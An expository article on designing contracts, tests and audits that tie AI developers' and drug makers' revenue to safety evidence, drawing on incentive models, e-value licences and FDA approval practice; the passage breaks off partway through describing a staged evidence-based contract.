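# Tying AI developers' revenue to safety tests and repeated inspection: the design of contracts and audits

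## How tests, revenue and inspections change a firm's choices

A regulator usually cannot see how much a company spends on making its product safe, but it can test the product, let the company earn money only if the product passes, and inspect again later. Drug agencies, energy-label programmes and the bodies that certify medical devices work this way. A growing number of laws and proposals would take a similar approach to AI developers, meaning companies that build AI models and seek permission or payment to supply them.

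The regulator writes the rule, and the firm decides how much to spend on safety and whether to apply. A tester, who may work for the regulator or for a private company hired by the firm, examines the product and reports a result. A firm whose product passes gets a certificate (a formal statement that a product or firm has passed a stated test) or a licence (permission to sell, which may cap how much the holder can earn).

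Without outside pressure, firms tend to spend too little on safety because others bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI companies have less reason to pay for preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Tying revenue to a safety test result gives companies some of the missing incentive to prevent harm.

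### What the regulator cannot see

Moral hazard is the risk that a firm will save money by doing less when others can't see its effort. In the textbook case, people with full insurance may become more careless. The Nobel Prize's popular background to its economics award (2016) attributes the problem to a conflict of interest and actions that nobody can perfectly observe. Safety work involves both, because the firm pays for it while outsiders get much of the benefit, and often only the firm's own engineers know how well they did it.

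Adverse selection arises when a firm knows its product's quality before the regulator does, so it may put a bad product forward. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credits the idea to George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons". Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, use a simple version that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose half of all sellers have a product that is worth 100 to buyers and costs 70 to make, and the other half have one that is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. Buyers who cannot tell the products apart will pay at most 60, the average value. The good sellers would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave, and only the bad product remains. A trustworthy test brings the good sellers back by letting buyers identify the better product.

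No real test is fully trustworthy. A test can pass a bad product (a false pass) or fail a good one (a false fail). Stringency is how hard a test is to pass. Raising the pass mark, adding tests or requiring stronger evidence increases stringency, which normally means fewer false passes but more false fails.

### Two conditions

Let R be the revenue a firm earns if its product passes, after production costs. Let c be the cost of the safety work and F the total of the test fees. A firm passes with probability p if it invests in safety, and with a lower probability q if it bluffs by taking the tests without investing. On average, the firm earns pR − c − F if it invests, qR − F if it bluffs, and nothing if it stays out.

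The investment condition is that a firm earns more by investing than by skipping the work and hoping to pass:

(p − q)R ≥ c

The participation condition is that a firm which invests expects to gain by entering the scheme:

pR ≥ c + F

Fees don't affect an applicant's decision to invest, because it pays them either way. That decision depends on the gap between p, the chance of passing if the firm invests, and q, the chance if it doesn't. A test that nearly everyone fails leaves little gap, so it gives a firm almost no reason to invest. If investing is what turns a bad product into a good one, then q is the rate of false passes and 1 − p is the rate of false fails.

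Bluffing is better for a firm than staying out whenever qR is greater than F. This condition matters for firms that cannot make their product safe at a reasonable cost, since their only alternative to bluffing is staying out.

All this assumes a firm that cares only about average earnings and earns nothing extra without the certificate. A risk-averse firm would want a larger reward before it paid for safety work, because a mistaken test failure could waste that spending.

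### An invented example

In this example, R = 100 and c = 50. The firm pays 5 up front for each test, and its product must pass all k tests. The tests are independent, and the chance of passing each one is 0.95 if the firm invested and 0.60 if it did not.

| Tests (k) | p | q | (p − q)R | Expected profit if it invests | Expected profit if it bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
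| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 54.3 | 30.3 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 64.1 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 68.5 | 11.5 | −7.0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 69.6 | 2.4 | −17.2 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 68.8 | −6.5 | −25.3 |

With one test, investing adds 35 to the firm's expected revenue but costs 50, so the firm bluffs by entering without investing, and expects to earn 55 rather than 40. With two to five tests, the firm invests. A firm that could not invest would still make money by bluffing if there were two or three tests, but would lose money with four or more. With six tests, even a firm that invests expects to lose about 6.5, so no firm applies.

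More testing helps at first because each extra test removes 40% of the bluffer's remaining chance of passing and only 5% of the investor's. After five tests the bluffer's chance is down to 8%, so a sixth can lower it only slightly. The sixth test mostly hurts the investor, which loses 3.9 in expected revenue and pays another 5 in fees. It also narrows the gap between p and q.

This result depends on the tests being independent. If the tester repeated the same test and a product that passed once always passed again, q would stay at 0.60 while the fees rose, and no number of tests would make investing worthwhile.

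The regulator can also relax the rule that a product must pass every test. Suppose it keeps six tests but allows one failure. A firm that invests now passes 97% of the time and expects to gain 16.7, while a firm that bluffs passes 23% of the time and expects to lose 6.7. This restores the right incentives for both firms, but any firm that bluffs anyway is more likely to pass.

Higher revenue encourages firms to invest, but it also attracts bluffers. If R doubles to 200, the gap is worth 70, so even a single test makes investing the better choice, and a firm that invests will accept as many as eleven tests. Four tests kept bluffers out at R = 100, but at R = 200 a bluffer facing four tests expects to gain 5.9. It takes a fifth test to make bluffing unprofitable again. A regulator that lets a product earn more therefore has reason to make the test stricter, and has room to do so before firms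 that invest drop out.

### Strict tests and the firms that stay away

More careful models also produce exits like the one at six tests. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider of an AI model and several competing companies that build it into their services. A minimum safety level never lowers investment in safety, and a binding one raises it. If the level is too high, however, the companies may refuse to use the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which in the terms above sets p to 1 and q to 0. Nobody can bluff, so the participation condition is the only remaining constraint. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and a regulator worried about those might be content to see a provider leave.

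Losing some applicants can be worthwhile even when there is no risk of catastrophe. In *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, Xiao (2024) models firms that differ in ability, meaning how little it costs them to improve quality, and looks for the rating scheme that yields the highest average quality. If most firms are able, the best scheme is a pass/fail test with a pass mark so high that even the most able firms must invest more than they would if buyers could see quality directly. Some less able firms give up, but the extra investment by the more able firms more than makes up for this. If most firms are less able, the best minimum standard is one that the least able can just reach. In *Optimal Quality Certification*, Zapechelnyuk (2020) also finds that simple schemes such as pass/fail rules are optimal under moral hazard, given standard assumptions.

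A voluntary scheme has to attract applicants, and coarse grades can attract more of them than exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, take quality as fixed and study which grading scheme tells buyers most when applying is costly. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and applying costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 0.8 apply. If it publishes only a pass for anything above 0.5, half of all sellers apply, because those just above 0.5 get the same grade as the best, and buyers' average squared error falls by about half. Real labels fit this pattern. Of 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels had fine or exact grades, though five is a small sample. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common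 Values*, reach a related result, that a regulator who wants buyers to be well informed prefers a less precise test because more sellers then get certified.

Some of the theory supports stricter standards rather than leniency. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who do not know their own quality and choose which test to take. In this model, raising the standard can improve information and cut wasteful spending on tests.

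eBay provides evidence from an actual market. In 2009 it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with one that was harder to earn. Sellers now also needed at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales over the previous year, with few complaints. Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Steven Tadelis studied the change with eBay's own data, and the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) summarises their findings. More new sellers entered at the top and bottom of the quality range, and fewer in the middle. Once decent mid-range sellers had lost their badges, having no badge was a weaker sign of poor quality, so the worst sellers could charge more. That last effect depends on unbadged sellers being free to trade, so a licence that firms need before they can sell at all should not produce it.

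### Inspections after the test

A firm that passed before launch can still put less effort into safety afterwards. Many schemes therefore add surveillance audits, which are repeat inspections after certification. The timing of these audits matters as well as their number.

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, model how pay and inspections together affect whether a firm takes a costly safety step. If the firm skips the step, harm follows with some probability, and the firm forfeits its pay if harm occurs. The regulator can also inspect at random, and an inspection always reveals whether the firm took the step. With the same R = 100 and c = 50, suppose skipping leads to harm 5% of the time. Without inspections, skipping saves the firm 50 and costs it 5 on average. To make skipping unattractive, the regulator has to inspect with a probability of about 47%.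 Doubling the pay to 200 lowers that probability to about 21%.

Pay and inspection can partly replace each other. Fallah and Jordan prove that when harm is rare enough, no share of the product's value will keep the firm honest without inspections. They also find that when safety work costs more, the firm needs higher pay but not necessarily more inspection, because the higher pay also helps keep it honest. One slightly worrying result is that a regulator with a limited budget may inspect the firms that are cheap to inspect and ignore many of the others, which gives firms a reason to make themselves expensive to inspect.

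### Effort that goes into passing

Besides doing the safety work or doing nothing, the two options considered so far, a firm can spend money on looking safe. Suppose that in the example it spends 10 on preparing for the tests, which has no effect on safety but raises its chance of passing each test from 0.60 to 0.95. It then passes as often as a firm that spent 50 on real safety work, so it is 40 better off at any number of tests and any level of revenue. With six tests, the firm that games them still expects to make 33.5, although the firm that invests in safety has already left.

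*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) analyses a long-running version of this problem, in which a regulator (or an employer with a new hire) keeps testing until it decides to accept or reject. A bad type can spend resources to imitate a good one. Testing harder for signs of quality increases the reward for imitating, and testing harder for signs of trouble increases the penalty for not imitating. Past a certain intensity, the bad type starts to imitate and the results stop being informative. The regulator therefore has to keep the tests weak enough that imitation is not worthwhile. If it waits, it ends up accepting only good types and rejecting only bad ones. If the delay outweighs the benefit of more testing, it decides at once and tolerates some mistakes.

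### What a scheme can vary

Revenue can depend on a single pass or on a grade, or arrive in stages. It can also rise with an e-value, a non-negative score for the evidence that a product meets the standard. The score averages at most 1 when the product does not meet it. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), regulators could build workable rules on a family of betting-style tests that includes these scores.

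The pass mark and the number of tests are separate decisions, as the case of six tests with one failure forgiven showed. When to test is a third decision. Testing before launch delays revenue, but waiting until after launch means that problems are caught only once the product is in use.

Stahl and Strausz argue that who pays the tester changes what buyers learn. When sellers pay, buyers can take a missing certificate as a bad sign, whereas when buyers pay, a profit-seeking certifier gains from keeping them unsure so that they order more checks. They favour having sellers pay, but they deliberately set aside bribery and manipulation, the main worry when a firm pays its own tester. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, warn that private auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the firms they audit. Across nine audit regimes for high-risk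 industries, they found that public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to outsiders was large and claims were costly to verify, but they did not measure which regimes worked better.

Finally, a firm that fails can be fined as well as losing sales. In the example, a fine of 50 makes a single test enough, because investing is then worth 37.5 and bluffing 35. In the five-test version, the same fine makes the firm that invests leave, because it fails 23% of the time through no fault of its own and its expected profit drops from 2.4 to −8.9. Fines also don't work on a start-up that has no assets to pay them.

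## Drug approval in the United States: matching the reward to the strictness of the test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. A company pays for clinical trials before approval, and it earns nothing from the drug unless the FDA accepts the results. The company often knows more than the FDA about how well the drug works, because it has seen the earlier research. Statisticians and economists have used drug approval to work out how strict a test should be, given how much money a company can earn by passing.

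*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trial that costs $10 million. Every drug either works or is useless, and the company knows which. A useless drug passes 5% of the time, and a drug that works passes 80% of the time (the trial's power). If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug would earn $5 million on average, less than the trial costs, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would earn $50 million on average, or $40 million after paying for the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every one that works, 56% of the drugs approved in this second case would be useless, even though the trial is as accurate as before.

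### The cost-over-revenue rule

The company in this example cannot change its drug's quality, so the regulator faces adverse selection but no moral hazard. As before, a bluffer applies whenever qR is greater than F. With q as the false-pass rate and the cost of the trial as the fee F, bluffing stops paying when

false-pass rate ≤ trial cost ÷ revenue from approval

Tetenov (2016) had already derived this rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing* and showed that a regulator can screen out undesirable applicants by committing to it in advance.

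For a $10 million trial and a $1 billion drug, the rule gives 1%. The regulator can tighten the test from 5% to 1%, or keep the 5% test and cap the company's earnings at $200 million. Either change cuts the bluffer's average profit to zero. Bates and colleagues' example tightens the test to 0.5%, so the bluffer loses $5 million on average.

If the trial's result follows a normal distribution, tightening the test from 5% to 1% without enlarging the trial lowers the chance that a drug that works will pass from 80% to about 56%. The company could restore the 80% by recruiting about 60% more patients. The cap leaves the chance at 80% but cuts the company's expected profit to $150 million, compared with about $554 million under the stricter test. The company would therefore prefer the stricter test, but patients would do better with the cap, as long as $150 million is enough to make the company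 run the trial.

The false-pass rate in the rule applies to the whole application. If a company tests a useless drug on five independent outcomes at 5% each and needs only one success, it passes about 23% of the time, which makes applying profitable even when approval is worth just $100 million. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) finds that the right correction for testing several outcomes depends on the cost of the research. Regulators should demand stronger evidence on each outcome if extra outcomes cost nothing to test, but no correction is necessary if the cost rises in proportion to the number of outcomes.

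### Licences that grow with the evidence

Bates and colleagues also consider a more flexible scheme, in which the profit cap in the company's licence depends on the trial result, ranging from near zero for a weak result to a high cap for a strong one. To deter companies from running trials of drugs they know don't work, the regulator must set the caps so that a useless drug's cap is, on average, no higher than the cost of the trial.

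E-values are the natural tool for this because their average is at most 1 for a useless drug. A simple example is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the drug works divided by their probability if it does not. Suppose 50% of patients recover with a useless drug and 60% with a good one. Each patient who recovers multiplies the ratio by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and each patient who does not multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. With a useless drug the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the average ratio stays at 1 however many patients join the trial. With a good drug the average multiplier is 1.04, so the average ratio grows to about 50 after 100 patients.

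The company receives a licence to earn an amount equal to the score multiplied by the cost of the trial. If a trial of 100 patients costs $10 million, 60 recoveries give a score of 7.5 and a licence to earn $75 million. With 50 recoveries, the score is 0.13 and the licence is worth $1.3 million. A company with a useless drug gets a licence worth $10 million on average, which only covers the cost of the trial.

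A licence rule deters every bluffer exactly when the licence equals an e-value times the entry cost. If the licence has this form, a bluffer cannot expect to profit. Conversely, if a rule deters every bluffer, the licence divided by the cost is never negative and averages at most 1 for every useless drug, so it is an e-value. The pass/fail test with a $200 million cap is one such rule, because a useless drug earns a licence worth 20 times the cost in 5% of trials and nothing in the rest, which gives an average of 1.

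A licence can also depend on the p-value, the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the drug were useless. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, suggest a licence equal to the trial cost divided by twice the square root of the p-value. For a $10 million trial, that is $22 million at a p-value of 0.05, $50 million at 0.01 and $500 million at 0.0001. A licence inversely proportional to the p-value itself would fail because, although useless drugs rarely produce very small p-values, the licences for those results would be so large that a bluffer's average licence would be infinite.

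The regulator may not know how much a drug could earn. Bates and colleagues propose that it offer every licence of this kind and let the company choose one before the trial. A company that knows how good its drug is, and wants the highest average profit, will choose an all-or-nothing licence whose false-pass rate equals the trial cost divided by revenue. The company therefore picks, without revealing its revenue, the cut-off the regulator would have wanted. The rate is 20% for a drug that would earn five times the trial cost, which lets more good drugs through than the usual 5%, and 2% for a drug that would earn fifty times the cost. They also prove that, when the regulator does not know how many candidate drugs are useless, it gets the best worst-case result from schemes that deter companies from testing drugs they know are useless. Any other scheme does harm once nearly all the candidates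 are useless.

*Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that likelihood-ratio rewards encourage companies to exaggerate how well their drugs work. In the example above, a company whose drug helps 60% of patients could claim that it helps 70%. The multipliers would become 1.4 and 0.6, and the average multiplier would rise from 1.04 to 1.08. A company whose drug doesn't work would still gain nothing on average, but the regulator could no longer trust the success rate claimed for an effective drug. Ramdas constructs other e-values under which an honest claim earns the most. Bates and colleagues also extend their licences to trials that run in stages, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies a related problem.

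### Would a placebo pay under the FDA's rules?

Bates and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the FDA. They assume the final trials cost $50 million in total. Some published estimates are close to $300 million, but a bluffer would choose a small, cheap trial. They simplify the FDA's practice to three rules, all using two-sided p-values. At the usual 0.05 cut-off, a useless drug therefore appears to help in 2.5% of trials.

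| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Break-even profit | Average gain if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both below 0.05 | 0.0625% | $80 billion | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial, below 0.01 | 0.5% | $10 billion | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, either below 0.05 | 4.94% | about $1 billion | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

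The two-trial rule deters bluffing for all but a handful of extremely profitable drugs, but the third rule fails to deter it for fairly ordinary ones. The third rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve aducanumab (Aduhelm), an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

These figures probably overstate how tempting it is to bluff. Bates and colleagues point out that the figures omit lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, and any further evidence the FDA may demand. Insurers may also refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal results.

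Tetenov estimates that a much looser standard, a false-pass rate of about 15%, is low enough to deter bluffers in an average late-stage trial. The two results are compatible, because Tetenov considers an average drug while Bates and colleagues look at unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. But a 15% rate for every drug would not deter bluffing in those unusual cases. Bates and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier proposal for cut-offs of up to 30%, which accounted for the harm of wrong decisions but left out the extra useless drugs that companies would submit.

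The FDA has since changed its default to one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from a related disease. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad a senior official there. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law had not required two trials since 1997. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials were still concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

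If the FDA accepted a single trial at the 0.05 cut-off and looked at nothing else, a placebo would pass 2.5% of the time. The break-even profit would fall from $80 billion to $2 billion, or to $1 billion if dropping the second trial also halved the cost. The actual policy is stricter because it also requires confirmatory evidence. Past single-trial approvals also rested on strong results. Bates and colleagues cite a finding that all such approvals from 2012 to 2016, outside cancer and rare diseases, had p-values below 0.005. How well the new default deters bluffers depends on whether the FDA keeps asking for results this strong, and on how easily a company can produce confirmatory evidence for a useless drug.

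Prasad and Makary expect the change to reduce companies' costs substantially. That should bring in more good drugs, although BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) doubted that it would produce the "surge" in drug development that Makary predicted. But under the cost-over-revenue rule, a cheaper trial needs a stricter cut-off, because a bluffer has less to lose when the trial costs less.

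### Companies with good drugs that stay away

A strict test can also keep out companies whose drugs work. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies this with a model in which each company decides whether to enter and how many patients to recruit. The company pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient, and its drug may be better or worse than the existing treatment. Extra patients improve a better drug's chance of passing, so its company keeps recruiting until one more patient would cost more than they bring in. A larger trial makes a worse drug less likely to pass, so its company runs the smallest trial allowed.

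For any p-value cut-off, companies enter only if their drug's effectiveness is above a certain level, the participation threshold. Loosening the cut-off lowers this threshold. At one critical cut-off, the threshold equals the effectiveness of the existing treatment. The regulator's errors follow different patterns above and below this critical cut-off.

- **Stricter than the critical cut-off:** only companies with better drugs enter, so there are no false passes. Some companies with better drugs stay out, and loosening the test brings them in.
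- **Looser than the critical cut-off:** every company with a better drug enters, and further loosening helps those drugs to pass. But companies with worse drugs start to enter too, so false passes rise.

In this model, the regulator therefore has no reason to set the cut-off below the critical value, no matter how much worse it considers passing a bad drug than missing a good one. How it weighs those two harms affects only how far above the critical value it sets the cut-off.

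A regulator that looks only at its own rejections might wrongly conclude that loosening the cut-off had backfired. Loosening it sometimes raises the failure rate among good drugs that enter, because the new entrants are only slightly better than the existing treatment and often fail. The regulator still misses fewer good drugs overall, because the companies behind these new entrants would otherwise not have applied.

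The critical cut-off also follows the cost-over-revenue rule. A drug that is exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with a probability equal to the cut-off, whatever the size of the trial. So its maker breaks even when the cut-off equals the sum of the fixed cost and the cost of the smallest trial, divided by revenue.

Hossain and colleagues estimate this critical value from public data. They put the median fixed cost at about $650 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for heart drugs and $886 million for vaccines. Revenues range from about $1 billion to $50 billion. In each category, they find that the critical value for a drug with roughly the median revenue is 0.05, the usual cut-off. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, it is between 0.1 and 0.2, so in their model the FDA could at least double its cut-off for such a drug without any false passes.

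That conclusion depends heavily on which costs count. Hossain and colleagues include research and development in their fixed costs, but a company has already paid for these by the time it plans its final trials. Bates and colleagues worry about a bluffer with an abandoned drug, which compares the possible revenue only with the cost still to come. If that cost is $50 million, the right cut-off for the same $5 billion drug is 1%, not 10% to 20%. Hossain and colleagues also simplify the FDA's two-trial requirement to a single 0.05 cut-off, which a useless drug would pass far more often than the actual requirement. The match between 0.05 and median revenues is therefore weak evidence that the FDA's actual standard is about right.

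The point about low-revenue drugs is more robust. Suppose a cancer drug has $650 million of fixed costs and needs a trial of 1,000 patients at roughly $130,000 each, for a total of $780 million. To break even, the company needs a 16% chance of passing if approval would bring in $5 billion, but a 52% chance if it would bring in $1.5 billion. A strict test is therefore most likely to discourage effective drugs with low expected revenue, including cheap medicines and many orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases.

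In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance meant to help companies develop individualised therapies for rare diseases, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The cost-over-revenue rule supports looser statistical tests for such treatments only if their revenue is small compared with the cost of testing. A drug with few patients but a very high price might bring in too much revenue to qualify.

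One looser cut-off for all drugs would also encourage companies to bluff with the most profitable ones. Hossain and colleagues reply that a useless drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because doctors and regulators would notice that it did not work. They may be right, but bluffing can be profitable with less revenue than that. With a 10% cut-off, a useless drug has a 10% chance of passing, so a company with $50 million still to spend would profit on average if the drug, once approved, earned more than $500 million before anyone found out.

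### Companies that are unsure about their own drugs

The argument so far assumes that every company knows whether its drug works, but Bates and colleagues admit that companies seldom do. They still see the cost-over-revenue rule as a minimum standard, because the supply of abandoned drug candidates is seemingly endless and a looser rule could make many of them worth testing.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) assumes that companies have only a belief about the chance that their drug works. In the opening example, where the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless stays out, but one that thinks its drug has a 1 in 15 chance of working breaks even by entering. If every applicant were in that position, the paper's formula implies that about 47% of approved drugs would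 be useless, even though no company knew its drug was useless when it applied. Tightening the test to 1% would raise the break-even chance to about 16% and cut the worst-case share of useless drugs to about 8%. When companies are unsure whether their drugs work, the regulator will typically need a stricter cut-off than cost divided by revenue.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect. A risk-averse company applies only when it is more confident in its drug, so its application is stronger evidence that the drug works. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with FDA-style figures in which trials cost $200 million, useless drugs earn at most $800 million, and effective drugs earn up to $50 billion. If an effective drug earns $50 billion, then with one trial at the 0.01 cut-off, up to 56% of approved drugs could be useless if companies are indifferent to risk, and up to 31% if they are highly risk-averse.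 With two trials, the limits fall to 13.5% and 5%. If an effective drug earns only $1 billion, the limit with one trial is about 2% for both kinds of company, so Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might relax the test for less lucrative drugs. These percentages are all upper limits, so they don't show how many useless drugs are on the market.

If a regulator overestimates companies' caution and relaxes the test, it will approve more ineffective drugs. Shi and colleagues warn that if it underestimates their caution, it may set a cut-off so strict that no company applies. Bates and colleagues' licences avoid the first problem because they deter even risk-neutral companies that know their drugs don't work, so they also deter cautious companies in the same position. But some cautious companies with good drugs may stay out too.

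### Can a regulator cap profits?

The FDA does not cap drug prices or profits, so the stricter test is the only remedy from the opening example that it can use. Licences based on e-values would require a new legal power.

Bates and colleagues argue that such a cap need not hold back good drugs, because a good drug's e-value grows exponentially with the size of the trial, and the company can run a large enough one. In the earlier example with 50% and 60% recovery rates, a trial of about 230 patients would typically produce an e-value of 100, enough for a $1 billion licence if the trial still cost $10 million.

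The harder problem is that the regulator needs to know what the trial cost. If a company overstates its cost by 50%, its licence is 50% larger for the same evidence, and bluffing becomes profitable again. The regulator would also have to track the profit from one drug over many years, when the company may sell dozens. A stricter cut-off needs less monitoring, though the regulator still has to forecast revenue before the drug goes on sale. Without any new law, insurers can make a company's earnings depend partly on how good its trial results were by paying less for drugs with weak evidence.

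## Approval in steps: releasing revenue as evidence builds up

If a company must finish its final trials before it can sell a drug, it may wait years for revenue, and patients with a fatal disease may die waiting. In 1992, in response to the HIV epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company start selling a drug on early evidence while it continues testing. This evidence usually concerns a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, which the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check for that benefit. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw approval for that use if it fails.

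### How many early approvals held up

The FDA granted 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, 189 of them have become full approvals, 45 have been withdrawn, and 110 still await a result. Most of the 110 are less than five years old. Of the 234 with a result, 81% became full approvals.

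Full approval does not always mean that patients live longer or better. Oncology Nursing News (2024) reported on a study of 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, but only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so at least nine received full approval without showing one. The study also found that the FDA increasingly bases these conversions on surrogate endpoints too.

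*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that the time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024, while the time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years. Part of this may be an artefact, because if the periods refer to approval dates, a drug approved in 2020 cannot yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at 23 withdrawn cancer uses whose early evidence came from trials with no comparison group. Withdrawal took five years on average, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1 years.

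### The incentive to delay

After accelerated approval a company is already earning, and the main thing the confirmatory trial can do is stop the revenue. Let r be the drug's yearly revenue under accelerated approval, s the chance that the confirmatory trial succeeds, and g the extra yearly revenue that full approval would bring. Putting off the result for a year preserves revenue of (1 − s)r on average and gives up sg. Delay therefore pays whenever

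(1 − s)r > sg

The less likely a drug is to pass its trial, the more the company gains by delaying the trial. Suppose the drug earns $200 million a year and full approval would add $50 million. If the trial has a 50% chance of success, a year's delay gains the company an expected $100 million and costs it $25 million. If the chance is 90%, the delay gains $20 million and costs $45 million, so the company does better to finish on time.

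Delay also makes bluffing more attractive. With the earlier figures of a $10 million trial and a 5% false-pass rate, a bluffer breaks even on average if a drug that passes earns $200 million, or one year of sales, before withdrawal. If withdrawal takes five years, the drug earns five times that amount.

A bad trial result reduces sales. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reported that use of the cancer drugs in one study fell after a negative confirmatory trial, even though they stayed on the market for other uses.

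*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted, and found that conversion took longer when the drug had initially shown little benefit or raised safety concerns. We would expect this from the incentive, but it would also happen if trials of very effective drugs reached clear results sooner.

Drug makers interviewed for *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) acknowledged the incentive to delay confirmatory trials but said that the vast majority of companies act in good faith. Some delays do have more ordinary causes. The lymphoma drug Folotyn received accelerated approval in 2009, and its confirmatory trial should finish in 2030. The confirmatory trials originally planned had not started when the drug was approved, so patients could soon get it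 without joining one. The company also had not settled on a dose for use with other treatments, and the drug later changed owners.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a US government inspector general, who found in 2022 that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials that were behind schedule. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

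### What the 2022 reform changed

In late 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before a drug receives accelerated approval. The act also requires companies to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

Starting the confirmatory trial early probably speeds up full approval. In the same group of 102 cancer approvals, the median time to full approval was 2.78 years if the trial was under way at accelerated approval and 5.59 years if it was not, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). But the comparison leaves out drugs that failed, and companies with promising drugs may start their trials sooner.

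The evidence on whether the reform sped up withdrawals is thin, because companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that, before the reform, the process took 11 months for Avastin in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent preterm birth. The only contested case since then, involving the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months. Most companies withdraw voluntarily when the FDA asks, and it was already asking more often before the law changed.

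Some confirmatory studies are still late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals* found that 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation were past their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the post-approval studies the FDA had ordered for drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue. But the FDA still acts on failed trials. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the agency withdrew approval for that use on 30 September 2026, after a confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival.

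The new requirement also makes it harder for small companies to enter. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living US patients, had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval. Under the new requirement, a company in that position has to find the money before it has a voucher to sell.

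### A contract that pays for evidence

Under accelerated approval, revenue grows with time on the market, even if the evidence doesn't improve. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Ben Chugg, Aritra Ghosh and Aaditya Ramdas design a contract in which revenue grows only as evidence builds up.

1. The regulator announces an entry cost, one or more reward schedules, and a stopping rule (the rule that decides when testing, or the contract, ends).
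2. The company pays the entry cost, which stands for the cost of setting up the research, and picks a schedule.
3. The company runs one stage of the trial, and the new data raise or lower a running evidence score.
4. The regulator pays any reward now due. The company then stops or runs another stage, unless the regulator's stopping rule has ended the contract.

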